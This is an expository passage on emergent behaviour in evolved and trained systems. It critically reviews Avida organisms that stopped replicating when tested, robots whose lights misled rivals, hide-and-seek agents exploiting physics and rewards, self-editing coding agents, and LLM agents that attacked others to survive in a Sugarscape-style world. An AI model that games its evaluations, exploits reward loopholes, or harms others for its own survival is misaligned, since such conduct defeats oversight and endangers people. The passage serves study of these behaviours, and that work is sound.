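The response of stopping in the test may well have evolved before any gain in speed. A mutant that stopped there but otherwise copied at its parent's speed would pass the test and could spread by chance. The test would then not detect any later gain in speed among its descendants, which would explain why replication rates did not rise immediately. If the system measured parents in the same test, the rule would also have protected the response. A descendant that lost it would have appeared much faster than its parent, whose measured rate was zero, so the system would have deleted it.

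Ofria next tested the organisms with the same random mix of inputs that they received outside the test. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. For example, a program could perform a task only when an input was odd.

Suppose a task doubles copying speed and 100 mutants arise that each perform it half the time. About 50 pass the test, and these copy themselves 1.5 times as fast as their parents on average. Copies without new mutations skip the test, so after two generations the 50 have about 113 descendants. If 100 mutants never perform the task and only replace themselves, there are still 100 after two generations.

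Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because an organism could no longer benefit from appearing to replicate slowly in a separate test.

Nobody wrote, foresaw or intended the stopping, and Ofria did not know that he was keeping the inputs constant. But it is less clear that the organisms deceived anyone. *AI Deception* (2023) describes the case as an AI system deceiving its evaluation, and claims that the organisms reproduced quickly when not under observation. However, Ofria could observe the main population too, which is how he noticed that replication rates were rising. The organisms responded to particular numbers, whether or not anyone was watching. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cites the case more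 cautiously, as deception that may have involved no strategy by the AI.

### A blue light and a crowded feeding place

Unlike the organisms that played dead, the robots had rivals to mislead. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues put ten robots at a time in a square arena with sides of 3 metres. A food source and a poison source, near opposite corners, both shone red. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second on the food disc and lost points at the same rate on the poison disc.

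Each robot could also turn on a blue light. Doing so carried no penalty and was not counted in the score. Only eight robots could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other off the food. If all ten shared the places equally, each could feed for at most 80 per cent of the time, but a robot that kept two rivals away could feed the whole time.

The controller had ten inputs, each connected directly to three outputs that drove the two tracks and the light. Eight inputs measured red and blue light in the four quarters of the robot's view, and two registered food and poison. The genome set the strengths of the 30 connections, and these strengths were random at first. The controllers evolved in a detailed physical simulation, and the experimenters later ran evolved genomes on real robots, which behaved the same way.

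The experimenters varied whether the members of a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the best individuals or the members of the best colonies reproduced. They evolved 20 populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations under each combination, and another 20 under each with the lights disabled.

| Colony members | Who reproduced | Where the lights shone | Foraging, compared with disabled lights |
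|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Members of the best colonies | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | The best individuals | Near food or, less often, near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Members of the best colonies | Near food or, less often, near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Away from food | Worse |

A clone that attracts others to the food may lose feeding time, but the others carry the same genome. An unrelated robot can still gain by helping if whole colonies reproduce together. The last row is the only one in which a robot that shares the food helps only its competitors. Changing either relatedness or the level of selection was enough to restore useful signals, so neither choice fully explains the result, as with the pellet robot's walk.

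Whether a light far from the food warned or misled other robots depended on how they responded to blue light. In seven of the eight populations of clones that marked the poison, robots moved away from blue light, so the light worked as a warning. Unrelated robots that competed individually also lit up away from the food, but in 17 of their 20 populations the robots tended to approach blue light, so the light worked as a lure.

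It is puzzling that robots evolved to approach a misleading light, because a signal and the response to it normally have to evolve together. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* notes that either one alone may be useless or harmful. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction arose from crowding. Early robots flashed their blue lights at random, but once later generations had evolved to stay at the food, most of the flashing happened there too. Approaching blue light then helped robots find food, which gave others an opportunity to mislead them by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction declined over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if selection was beginning to act against it.

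### Robots that hid the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied the competitive condition more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. In one experiment they forced the robots to flash at random half the time, and in another they let the flashing evolve. They also measured how much the lights revealed about the food.

To do this, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained, and calculated the proportion of time, *p*, that the food lay in each rank. The information index is

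*I* = 1 − *H*/ln 4, where *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any rank and 1 if it is always in the same rank. When flashing could evolve, the index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quarters were equally likely, the food was in the brightest quarter about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

The index then fell sharply. After 52 generations, robots were less likely to flash near food than near poison or elsewhere. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never flashed near food, although 11.2 per cent flashed there more than half the time. The lights remained more informative in the runs with forced flashing, so the fall depended on letting the flashing evolve.

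But the index never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues explain that hiding the food matters less as rivals pay less attention to the lights, so selection for hiding it weakens. Crowding also limits how well robots can hide it. If six robots at the food have their lights on 12 per cent of the time and four elsewhere have theirs on half the time, blue light is still about 15 times as dense at the food as elsewhere, because the feeding area covers only about 2.4 per cent of the arena.

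The index measures only whether the lights are informative. Lights that always pointed away from the food would score as high as lights that always pointed towards it, because robots could evolve to avoid the misleading lights. A low index with a weak attraction suggests that these robots mostly withheld information rather than spreading false information.

There is still some evidence that the lights did harm. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) evolved groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness. As relatedness increased, signals became more reliable and the robots foraged better. When the experimenters made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on foraging, so the effect depended on seeing the signals.

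Unrelated robots that could see blue light foraged worse than unrelated robots that could not. The paper attributes this to selection against giving away information through random flashing. That explains why the lights became less reliable, but not why robots that could see them did worse than robots that could never have used the information. A better explanation may be that lights elsewhere in the arena drew the seeing robots off course, although the extra inputs could also have made good controllers harder to evolve.

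### "Learned to lie"

The researchers' wording mostly matches these differences. The 2007 paper describes a "deceptive signaling strategy" in unrelated robots that competed individually. The 2009 paper describes robots that conceal and suppress information, but never calls them deceptive. The 2010 paper calls the signals of unrelated robots unreliable.

The press used stronger words, as in Live Science's headline *Robots Learn to Lie*. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, follows the experiment closely but treats concealing information as a form of deception. Popular Science (2009) reported that the robots "learned to lie" and that the designers had programmed the first generation to light up at the food. In fact, the robots' genes were random at the start, so there was no instruction to be honest for evolution to reverse. No individual robot learned anything either, because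 its connections stayed the same throughout its life.

Coverage of the 2007 experiment attributed motives to the robots and also described events that weren't part of it. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) described clan members luring away outsiders that the researchers had introduced, but the published experiment has no such condition. Abrams's *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* described heroes that died to save others, and Gizmodo had robots sending opponents "to their doom". The poison only took points away, so a robot on it could drive off again, and a clone that flashed there was helping robots that shared its genome.

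Discover (2005) similarly introduced Ofria's experiment as a case of digital organisms "outwitting him". A reader who knows only that phrase would probably not guess that the organisms were responding to a fixed set of numbers.

### Which kind of deception

Whether these behaviours count as deception depends on how deception is defined. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adapt the levels of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. They classify a stick insect's camouflage as passive deception and an opossum's playing dead as conditioned deception, because the opossum reacts to a threat but does so by instinct. Tactical deception requires acting in order to affect someone else's mental state, as a poker player does when bluffing.

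Biologists often use the word "deception" without implying an intent to deceive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) attributes deception in nature to natural selection rather than malice. The robots' misleading light signals, reported in 2007, seem to qualify in this sense if Floreano and colleagues are right that the signals evolved because they kept rivals away from the food.

The organisms are a more doubtful case of deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same main title as the 2023 paper, requires that a system induce false beliefs for its own benefit. Ofria's removal rule compared two replication rates and had no beliefs. Mitri and colleagues' definition of a signal does not mention beliefs, but it requires the receiver's response to have evolved as well. The robots' attraction to blue light had evolved, but Ofria wrote the rule that deleted fast mutants.

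### What would show a general ability

A sceptic can accept that the robots' lights misled others and still argue that the designers were mostly responsible for the behaviour. They built a light that other robots could see, gave ten robots eight feeding places, and let the best individuals reproduce. Ofria gave the organisms a test they could recognise from its input and penalised those that did well in it. On this view, selection only produced the response that each situation rewarded.

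No designer specified when the robots should flash or when the organisms should stop copying themselves. The organisms got past a test and the robots drew rivals away from food, so both had a working ability to mislead in those conditions. Calling this a general capacity for deception is a stronger claim, and three kinds of evidence would support it.

A general ability should transfer to new conditions. Ofria came closest to testing this when he changed the inputs. A response tied to the old numbers could not work with random ones, and the population evolved a different response. The ability to get past a changed test therefore seems to have belonged to the evolving population rather than to any one organism. A direct test would give organisms from the first population a different set of constant numbers, without further evolution. Lehman and colleagues report no such test. The evolved genomes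 did transfer from simulation to real robots, but this did not show that the robots could mislead others in a different arena or with a different signal.

A general ability should also allow some flexibility within a lifetime. A robot whose flashing attracted no other robots would ideally try something else. These robots could not learn to, because their connections were fixed. Apart from its current inputs, the controller had only a trace of having touched food or poison, which halved about every two-thirds of a second. The organisms behaved differently inside and outside the test, but a fixed rule with two outcomes could explain this. No organism was reported to have changed its rule during its life.

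The most important evidence for tactical deception is whether the deceiver responds to the receiver's state. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. A similar test for a robot would be whether it stops flashing when no rival is near, or when its rivals avoid blue light.

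The experimenters did not test whether signalling robots took receivers' responses into account, and their design made it unlikely that the robots could. The camera inputs registered only red and blue light, so a robot could not see an unlit rival except perhaps when the rival blocked a light. The experimenters did place robots near a flashing robot, but that showed only how receivers responded.

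Over generations, however, the receivers' response did affect the signallers. In 11 of the 20 populations in the 2009 experiment, selection against flashing near food was significantly stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light. Unlike a poker player, who adjusts during a game, the robots changed from one generation to the next, because some left more offspring than others.

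## Hide-and-seek agents: tool use that the reward did not mention

Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that nobody wrote, and it does so without reproduction. A program tries actions, receives a reward defined by a designer, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that the AI company OpenAI trained with this method to play hide-and-seek against one another. It reports that the agents learned to build forts, climb ramps and ride on boxes, and compares the process to an evolutionary arms race.

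### The game and its reward

Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena. The program placed fixed walls and rooms at random and scattered boxes and ramps among them. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps, push them and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 moves, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

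Agents received no reward during this preparation phase. On each of the remaining 144 moves, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Hiders who stayed out of sight throughout therefore finished with 144, however they hid. The designers also penalised agents that went too far outside the play area. Nothing in the reward concerned boxes, ramps or locks.

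### Training by gradient

A neural network received what an agent could sense and returned a probability for each possible action. During training, a value function predicted how much reward would follow from each situation. If an action led to more reward than predicted, the program changed the network's connection strengths to make that action more probable in similar situations. These changes followed the gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The training method limited the size of each update. If an action could become at most a fifth more likely each time, it would take about 22 updates to go from being tried 1 per cent of the time to more than half the time.

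Like selection by a fitness score, gradient training makes rewarded behaviour more common without anyone describing that behaviour, and it can only reinforce what agents already do occasionally by chance. Sims's program changed genomes at random and scored only each creature's overall performance, whereas gradient training varies the actions at random, then calculates which way to change every connection. It also needs no population of competing genomes. In most of the experiments, hiders and seekers used the same network, though each agent had its own memory. Agents with separate networks went through the same stages but needed more games.

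In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), Baker says, "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," although he also compares a newly learned skill to a beneficial mutation. The comparison fits a new skill's effect on the opposing team better than it fits how the skill arises, since each skill builds up over many calculated updates.

### From running away to riding on boxes

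Quanta Magazine gives the approximate number of games before each new strategy appeared:

| Games played | Side that changed | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early games | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build forts from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
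| 390 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the hiders |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock the boxes in advance |

The first four strategies did not surprise the researchers, who then suspected the agents had nothing more to discover. If they had stopped the experiment at that point, they would have reported an arms race that the hiders won. The riding appeared about 280 million games later, and nobody on the team had expected it. OpenAI describes some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported".

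Seekers could ride boxes because the simulated agents moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grip it and drive it along. A real person who stands on a crate and pulls at it goes nowhere, because the pull on the crate and the crate's pull on the person cancel out. Seekers needed a ramp to climb onto a box, but they could still walk up a locked ramp, since locking only stopped them from moving it.

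Someone who examined the movement rule with this question in mind could have predicted the exploit, as with Sims's swimmers. Sims corrected his physics, but Baker says box-riding was exciting. His team wanted to see what agents would discover, so an unplanned use of a box counted as a success.

### Opponents as a source of new tasks

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, explain why having an opponent might keep a player learning. They imagine a player learning alone to surround as much territory as possible on a 19-by-19 board. Once the player learns to place stones all along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent, each improvement by one player gives the other a new problem to solve. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of tasks an autocurriculum.

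The designers of hide-and-seek set a fixed reward based on who can see whom, but the behaviour it favoured depended on what the other side had learned. Locking a ramp gains the hiders nothing while the seekers don't know how to use ramps. Once the seekers do, the hiders can lose most of their points if they leave a ramp unlocked. Similarly, the traits that helped hosts in Tierra depended on their parasites.

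Opponents do not always make the tasks harder. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can keep switching moves to counter the opponent without ever getting better. The hiders' tasks did accumulate. By the last stage, they had to deal with the boxes and build a fort in the same 96 moves. But every step used boxes, ramps, walls or locks that the designers had supplied, and the reported sequence ended after six stages.

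### What changed when the design changed

When the experimenters varied several parts of the design, they found that the later strategies depended on more than the reward. Fewer stages appeared when they randomised less of the arena and the teams. A plausible reason is that agents in a nearly constant arena can memorise one good arrangement, while agents that face new walls and boxes every time need a way of hiding that works in many layouts.

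Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, also affected the results. With the two smallest batch sizes that OpenAI reports, about 8,000 and 16,000, the agents did not reach the ramp-locking stage in the number of games allowed. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches shortened training but had little effect on how many games the agents needed. The reward and the arena were the same in all these runs, so whether ramp locking appeared during a run depended partly on batch size.

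According to the programming news site Packt Hub, without the boundary penalty hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. A hider far outside the arena is hard to see, so this strategy satisfied the reward for hiding. The penalty is the only part of the reward that the designers wrote to discourage a particular strategy. Other exploits included hiders that used faults in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena, and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

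The most informative comparison replaced hide-and-seek with a reward for novelty. The program counted how often an agent had met each state of the world and gave larger rewards for rarer states. In a common version of this method, the reward for the *n*th visit to a state is 1/√*n*, so the reward for the hundredth visit is a tenth of that for the first. When the state included only the positions of the boxes, agents moved boxes around without apparent purpose. When it included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they interacted with the objects even less meaningfully.

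This comparison is good evidence that a world with movable boxes is not enough to produce forts. It does not show that forts were absent for lack of competition, because it removed the reward for staying hidden as well as the opponents. The researchers also judged by eye which behaviour was meaningful, and people recognise a fort more easily than a strategy with no everyday name.

### Objects that invite their own use

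A sceptic can say that the designers supplied tool use along with the tools. They filled an arena with objects that agents could push and lock and gave the hiders time to arrange them, which is the behaviour they then reported. Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, point out that the hide-and-seek agents could use their tools only by pushing and pulling.

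Their own experiment gives some support to this reading. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a tool and drag an object to the bottom of an arena, then compared how the same trained controller used tools of different shapes. It succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts with a T-shaped tool, which it used to hook the object, and in 45 per cent with a straight stick, which has no hook. In most of its successes with the stick, the arm made a wide sweep, and in about one in nine it hit the object as if with a bat. Nguyen and Choe conclude that the different shapes and the task largely made these behaviours necessary.

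The usual reply, that the reward did not specify any of the strategies, is true of hide-and-seek. It is a stronger reply there than it would be for Nguyen and Choe, whose reward included small bonuses for reaching the tool, grasping it and touching the object with it. But designers can contribute a great deal without specifying a strategy in the reward, as the designers of the homing robot did through its arena and sensors.

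The sceptical reading explains the forts and the ramp-climbing well. A box that can be locked in place is nearly a wall already, and ramps are for climbing. The researchers expected both strategies, presumably for this reason. The reading is less convincing about box-riding, because the designers provided boxes as obstacles and building material and did not think of them as vehicles. Even fort-building depended on the reward for hiding, as the novelty-seeking agents showed. The objects and the reward therefore produced the behaviour together, much as the regrowth and the encoding did for the pellet robot.

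### Skills that did not travel well

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, which bears on whether they had acquired a general capacity for using tools. They devised five tasks with the same kinds of objects, actions and observations as hide-and-seek. They then trained agents on each task and compared those that had already played hide-and-seek with novelty-seeking agents and with agents that started from scratch.

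| Task | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Discover the order in which boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than novelty-seeking agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | As good in the end as novelty-seeking agents, but slower to learn |

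The last result is the most damaging to the larger claim. These agents had built shelters in millions of games, yet this gave them no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but could not use this skill in other contexts, even after a little further training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were too entangled to adjust separately, and that the three better results came from reusing what it had learned about perceiving the world.

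The computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them animals' ability to solve unfamiliar problems. On this evidence, the 2019 agents were well fitted to one niche. They could use boxes and ramps as the arena and their opponents changed, so they had learned more than a fixed response to one situation, but they showed much less than a general understanding of tools.

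### The game with a pretrained agent

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to the game with agents built on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already learned from a vast amount of other material. One hider prepares the arena, then one seeker searches it. The agents see only generated video, act by writing short programs, and keep notes for later rounds. Each round has five games. Hiders built shelters by the fourth round, and seekers used ramps to cross walls by the tenth. One seeker whose jump fell short moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. Researchers had looked for this kind of flexibility in the transfer tests and not found it.

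The paper's abstract presents the difference between a few rounds and millions of games as a gain in learning efficiency. According to the main text, however, the numbers should not be treated as a direct ratio, because the new agents had already learned about objects, tools and geometry. Their training data may also have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. The return of forts and ramps is therefore not an independent rediscovery, though it fits the view that such objects lend themselves to these uses.

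Designers in 2026 still have to plan for reward misspecification, meaning a reward that an agent can raise without doing what the designer wanted. Hiders who run away with a box are an example, as are Sims's falling creatures. The fault is in the reward and the environment, so replacing selection with gradient training does not remove it. Chi and colleagues tried to close such loopholes in advance in the instructions they wrote for four other worlds. In one world, two dogs herd sheep into a pen, and the score depends on how many sheep are inside, so driving the same sheep in and out earns nothing extra. In another, a wheel loader cannot collect more points by putting the same rocks in place again. They also want automatic checks, run before any agent practises in a new world, to confirm that careless strategies fail. Such precautions work best against loopholes that somebody has already thought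 of, and nobody at OpenAI had imagined that a seeker would ride on a box.

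## Evolution with language models: training data as a design choice

Engineers use language models as players, as in the newer version of hide-and-seek, and also to write the mutations in evolutionary algorithms. The second use adds a design choice that Sims and Ray never faced, namely which text and code to train the model on.

### Mutations that resemble a programmer's edits

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. In Avida, a mutation replaced one instruction with another drawn at random from 26. A language model used to make mutations instead receives a whole program and returns an edited version. Because it has learned from code that people wrote, its edits tend to resemble edits people make. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls models in this role "intelligent mutation operators".

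*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The language model returned an edit that enlarged the classifier's network and changed its training method, with an explanation that a larger network could learn more complex features. One added line is 54 characters long, and an operator that picked each character at random from the 95 on a keyboard would write it about once in 10¹⁰⁷ attempts. Many other lines would have worked as well, but hardly any random strings of that length are valid code. Ray had to design a special language for Tierra so that programs could survive random changes, whereas engineers using a language model can evolve ordinary Python.

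The edits still vary because the model's word choice is partly random, and a score still determines which programs leave descendants. But the mutations are now informed by what useful programs look like.

### AlphaEvolve step by step

The user of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, supplies an evaluation function and a starting program, marks which parts of the program may change, and can add background such as equations or research papers. If the user wants the largest possible network of points and links with some property, for example, the evaluation function runs a candidate program, checks that the network it builds has the property, and returns the network's size as the score.

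AlphaEvolve stores scored programs in a database. In each round it draws one program as the parent and several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and a request for an improvement. A language model returns a list of edits, each with a passage to find and the text to replace it. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, scores the new program and adds it to the database. The team used two models, a fast one that proposed many edits and a stronger one that occasionally proposed better ones.

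The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, takes 49 when applied twice. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

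Matching the best known constructions is weak evidence of discovery, because the model may have read about them. If the improvements were really new, the model cannot have copied them, but it may have learned every technique in them from people.

Novikov and colleagues say that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". That description fits Avida better than AlphaEvolve. Avida's designers specified what to reward, and its mutations were random, not guided by any information about how to earn those rewards. In AlphaEvolve, the language model supplies much of the "how", which it learned from the work of people who had nothing to do with the project.

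Specifying the "what" can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. As with Sims's corrections, the final evaluation function does not show this work.

### Weakening the model and removing the evolution

In the AlphaEvolve team's ablations, good results depended on both a stronger model and the accumulation of changes. Graphcore's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the work, reports that results were worse when the system used only small models. They were also significantly worse when it repeatedly prompted for improvements to the starting program instead of building on earlier successes.

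The small models had also learned from human text, so this test compares more knowledge with less. To measure everything the model's knowledge contributes, in effect its active information, experimenters would have to replace the model's edits with random ones. Random edits would probably fail so completely on ordinary code that the experimenters would also need a different programming language, which would mean changing two choices at once.

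In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, using five language models on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings but not the program's structure. Structural changes were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Some of these may be trivial, such as a lone closing bracket, but the share of re-added lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Edits that resemble a programmer's can evidently also reintroduce ideas that have already failed, as programmers tend to do.

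Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned only their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method. With 24 evaluations each, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the best score their run reached. This is good evidence that ordinary tuning could replace much of the late evolution in these runs. It does not show that tuning could replace the early evolution, because the earlier rounds had already produced the structure of the tuned programs.

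In another test, the researchers returned to 36 points where a run had found a new best program and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76 per cent of the original's score. The model and the prompt therefore made much of each advance likely, though the particular program was one of many the model could have written. Selection had also helped to make the advance likely, because the prompt included earlier programs from the run.

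High scores did not always mean better programs. Two of the four systems did well on the public tests but worse on the hidden ones for at least 30 per cent of the competitive programming problems examined.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, a program through which a language model can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code.

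The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, which tests changes to real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two agents in the best agent's line of descent scored worse on SWE-bench than their parents, as also happened in the line leading to EQU in Avida.

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, the first agent wrote every change instead of the improved agents, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system always built on the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, and a bad change made later progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full system.

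They also ran the finished agent with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent; with o3-mini, the figures were 23 and 33 per cent. The evolved tools clearly help more than one model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote every change, so these results do not show how far the tools' evolution depended on that model. Its changes included letting the agent view selected lines of a file, replace one passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts and choose the best. Programmers have long worked in these ways, so the ideas probably came from the training data. The tests then showed which of them helped this agent.

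The archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, but later systems vary more of the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of whole clades (agents and their descendants). According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

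### A world in which agents could attack

In other experiments, the language model controls the creature instead of writing mutations. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and it died if it ran out. Agents could also send messages, share energy, or attack others and take theirs. The researchers did not instruct the agents to survive.

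In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could at most roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they ordered a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison.

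| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
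| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The "Shared energy" column refers to the original instructions, without the game sentence.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival-oriented habits and that larger models are more aggressive. The table only weakly supports the second claim, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked. The number of trials is also small. The averages and standard deviations they report for sharing fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would still arise about 8 per cent of the time.

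The poison test is ambiguous for another reason. The models that always obeyed made only about half as much progress towards the treasure as they did on a safe path, probably because the poison killed them on the way. An agent whose only goal was the treasure might also have turned back, because it could not collect the treasure if it died.

Reproduction is even weaker evidence. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially where food was plentiful, which Masumori and Ikegami read as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the instructions listed reproduction as one of six actions available at each step, so an agent choosing at random would reproduce on one in six of the steps when it had the resources to do so.

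### Rules, prompt or training text

These agents interact but do not evolve. Reproduction only adds another agent running on the same unchanged model, so selection has no inherited differences in the model to act on. Packard's agents acquired their low mutation rates during the simulation, whereas any tendency GPT-4o has to preserve itself was present before the first step.

The world's rules still matter, because they make energy scarce and let an attacker take it. GPT-4o attacked only occasionally in a larger simulation that had food, though that simulation also differed in other ways. The prompt may matter too. It does not set survival as a goal, but it includes a warning that an agent will "die" without energy and a statement that it can "attack and kill" others to get theirs. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wordings for the attack and saw similar behaviour, which is good evidence that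 the word "kill" was not responsible. They do not report testing a prompt without the warning about dying.

GPT-4o attacked in most trials and GPT-4.1 in none, although both had the same rules and prompt, so the difference must come from how OpenAI built and trained them. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the models' survival behaviour to training text, which is full of human reasoning about staying alive. This is plausible, but companies also train their models further to behave in particular ways, and the experiment did not vary either kind of training.

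The most decisive control would be to train two models identically, except that one model's training data contains no text about survival, and put both in the same world with the same prompt. This would be expensive, and removing all such text might be impossible. A simpler control would keep the same model and rules but describe the rules in neutral terms, so that energy becomes a counter, dying becomes leaving the grid and attacking becomes action 7. If the attacks stopped, that would show they depended on the words. A program that chooses actions at random would show what the rules produce without any language model. Experimenters would need to vary these choices in combination, since a model might attack only when food is scarce and the prompt also mentions death.

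### A shared letter among 24 agents

A published dispute about social conventions also centres on the role of training data. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same language model. The program repeatedly paired agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt listed an agent's last five interactions but did not mention a wider group. These agents did not evolve either, since nothing copied or deleted them.

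With three of the four language models tested, the groups settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. A simple mathematical model of the game followed a similar course, so agreement can arise in this game without a language model.

They made more difference to which letter won. In the mathematical model every letter is equally likely to win, but among the language-model agents some letters won much more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 had almost no preference at first, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. But after failing to match twice, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. By the third interaction, this kind of asymmetry had raised the overall share of M to 56.3 per cent, which made M more likely to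 win.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the language model and on which letter was established. With Llama 3.1, groups that had agreed on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any such agents.

### Whether the models already knew the game

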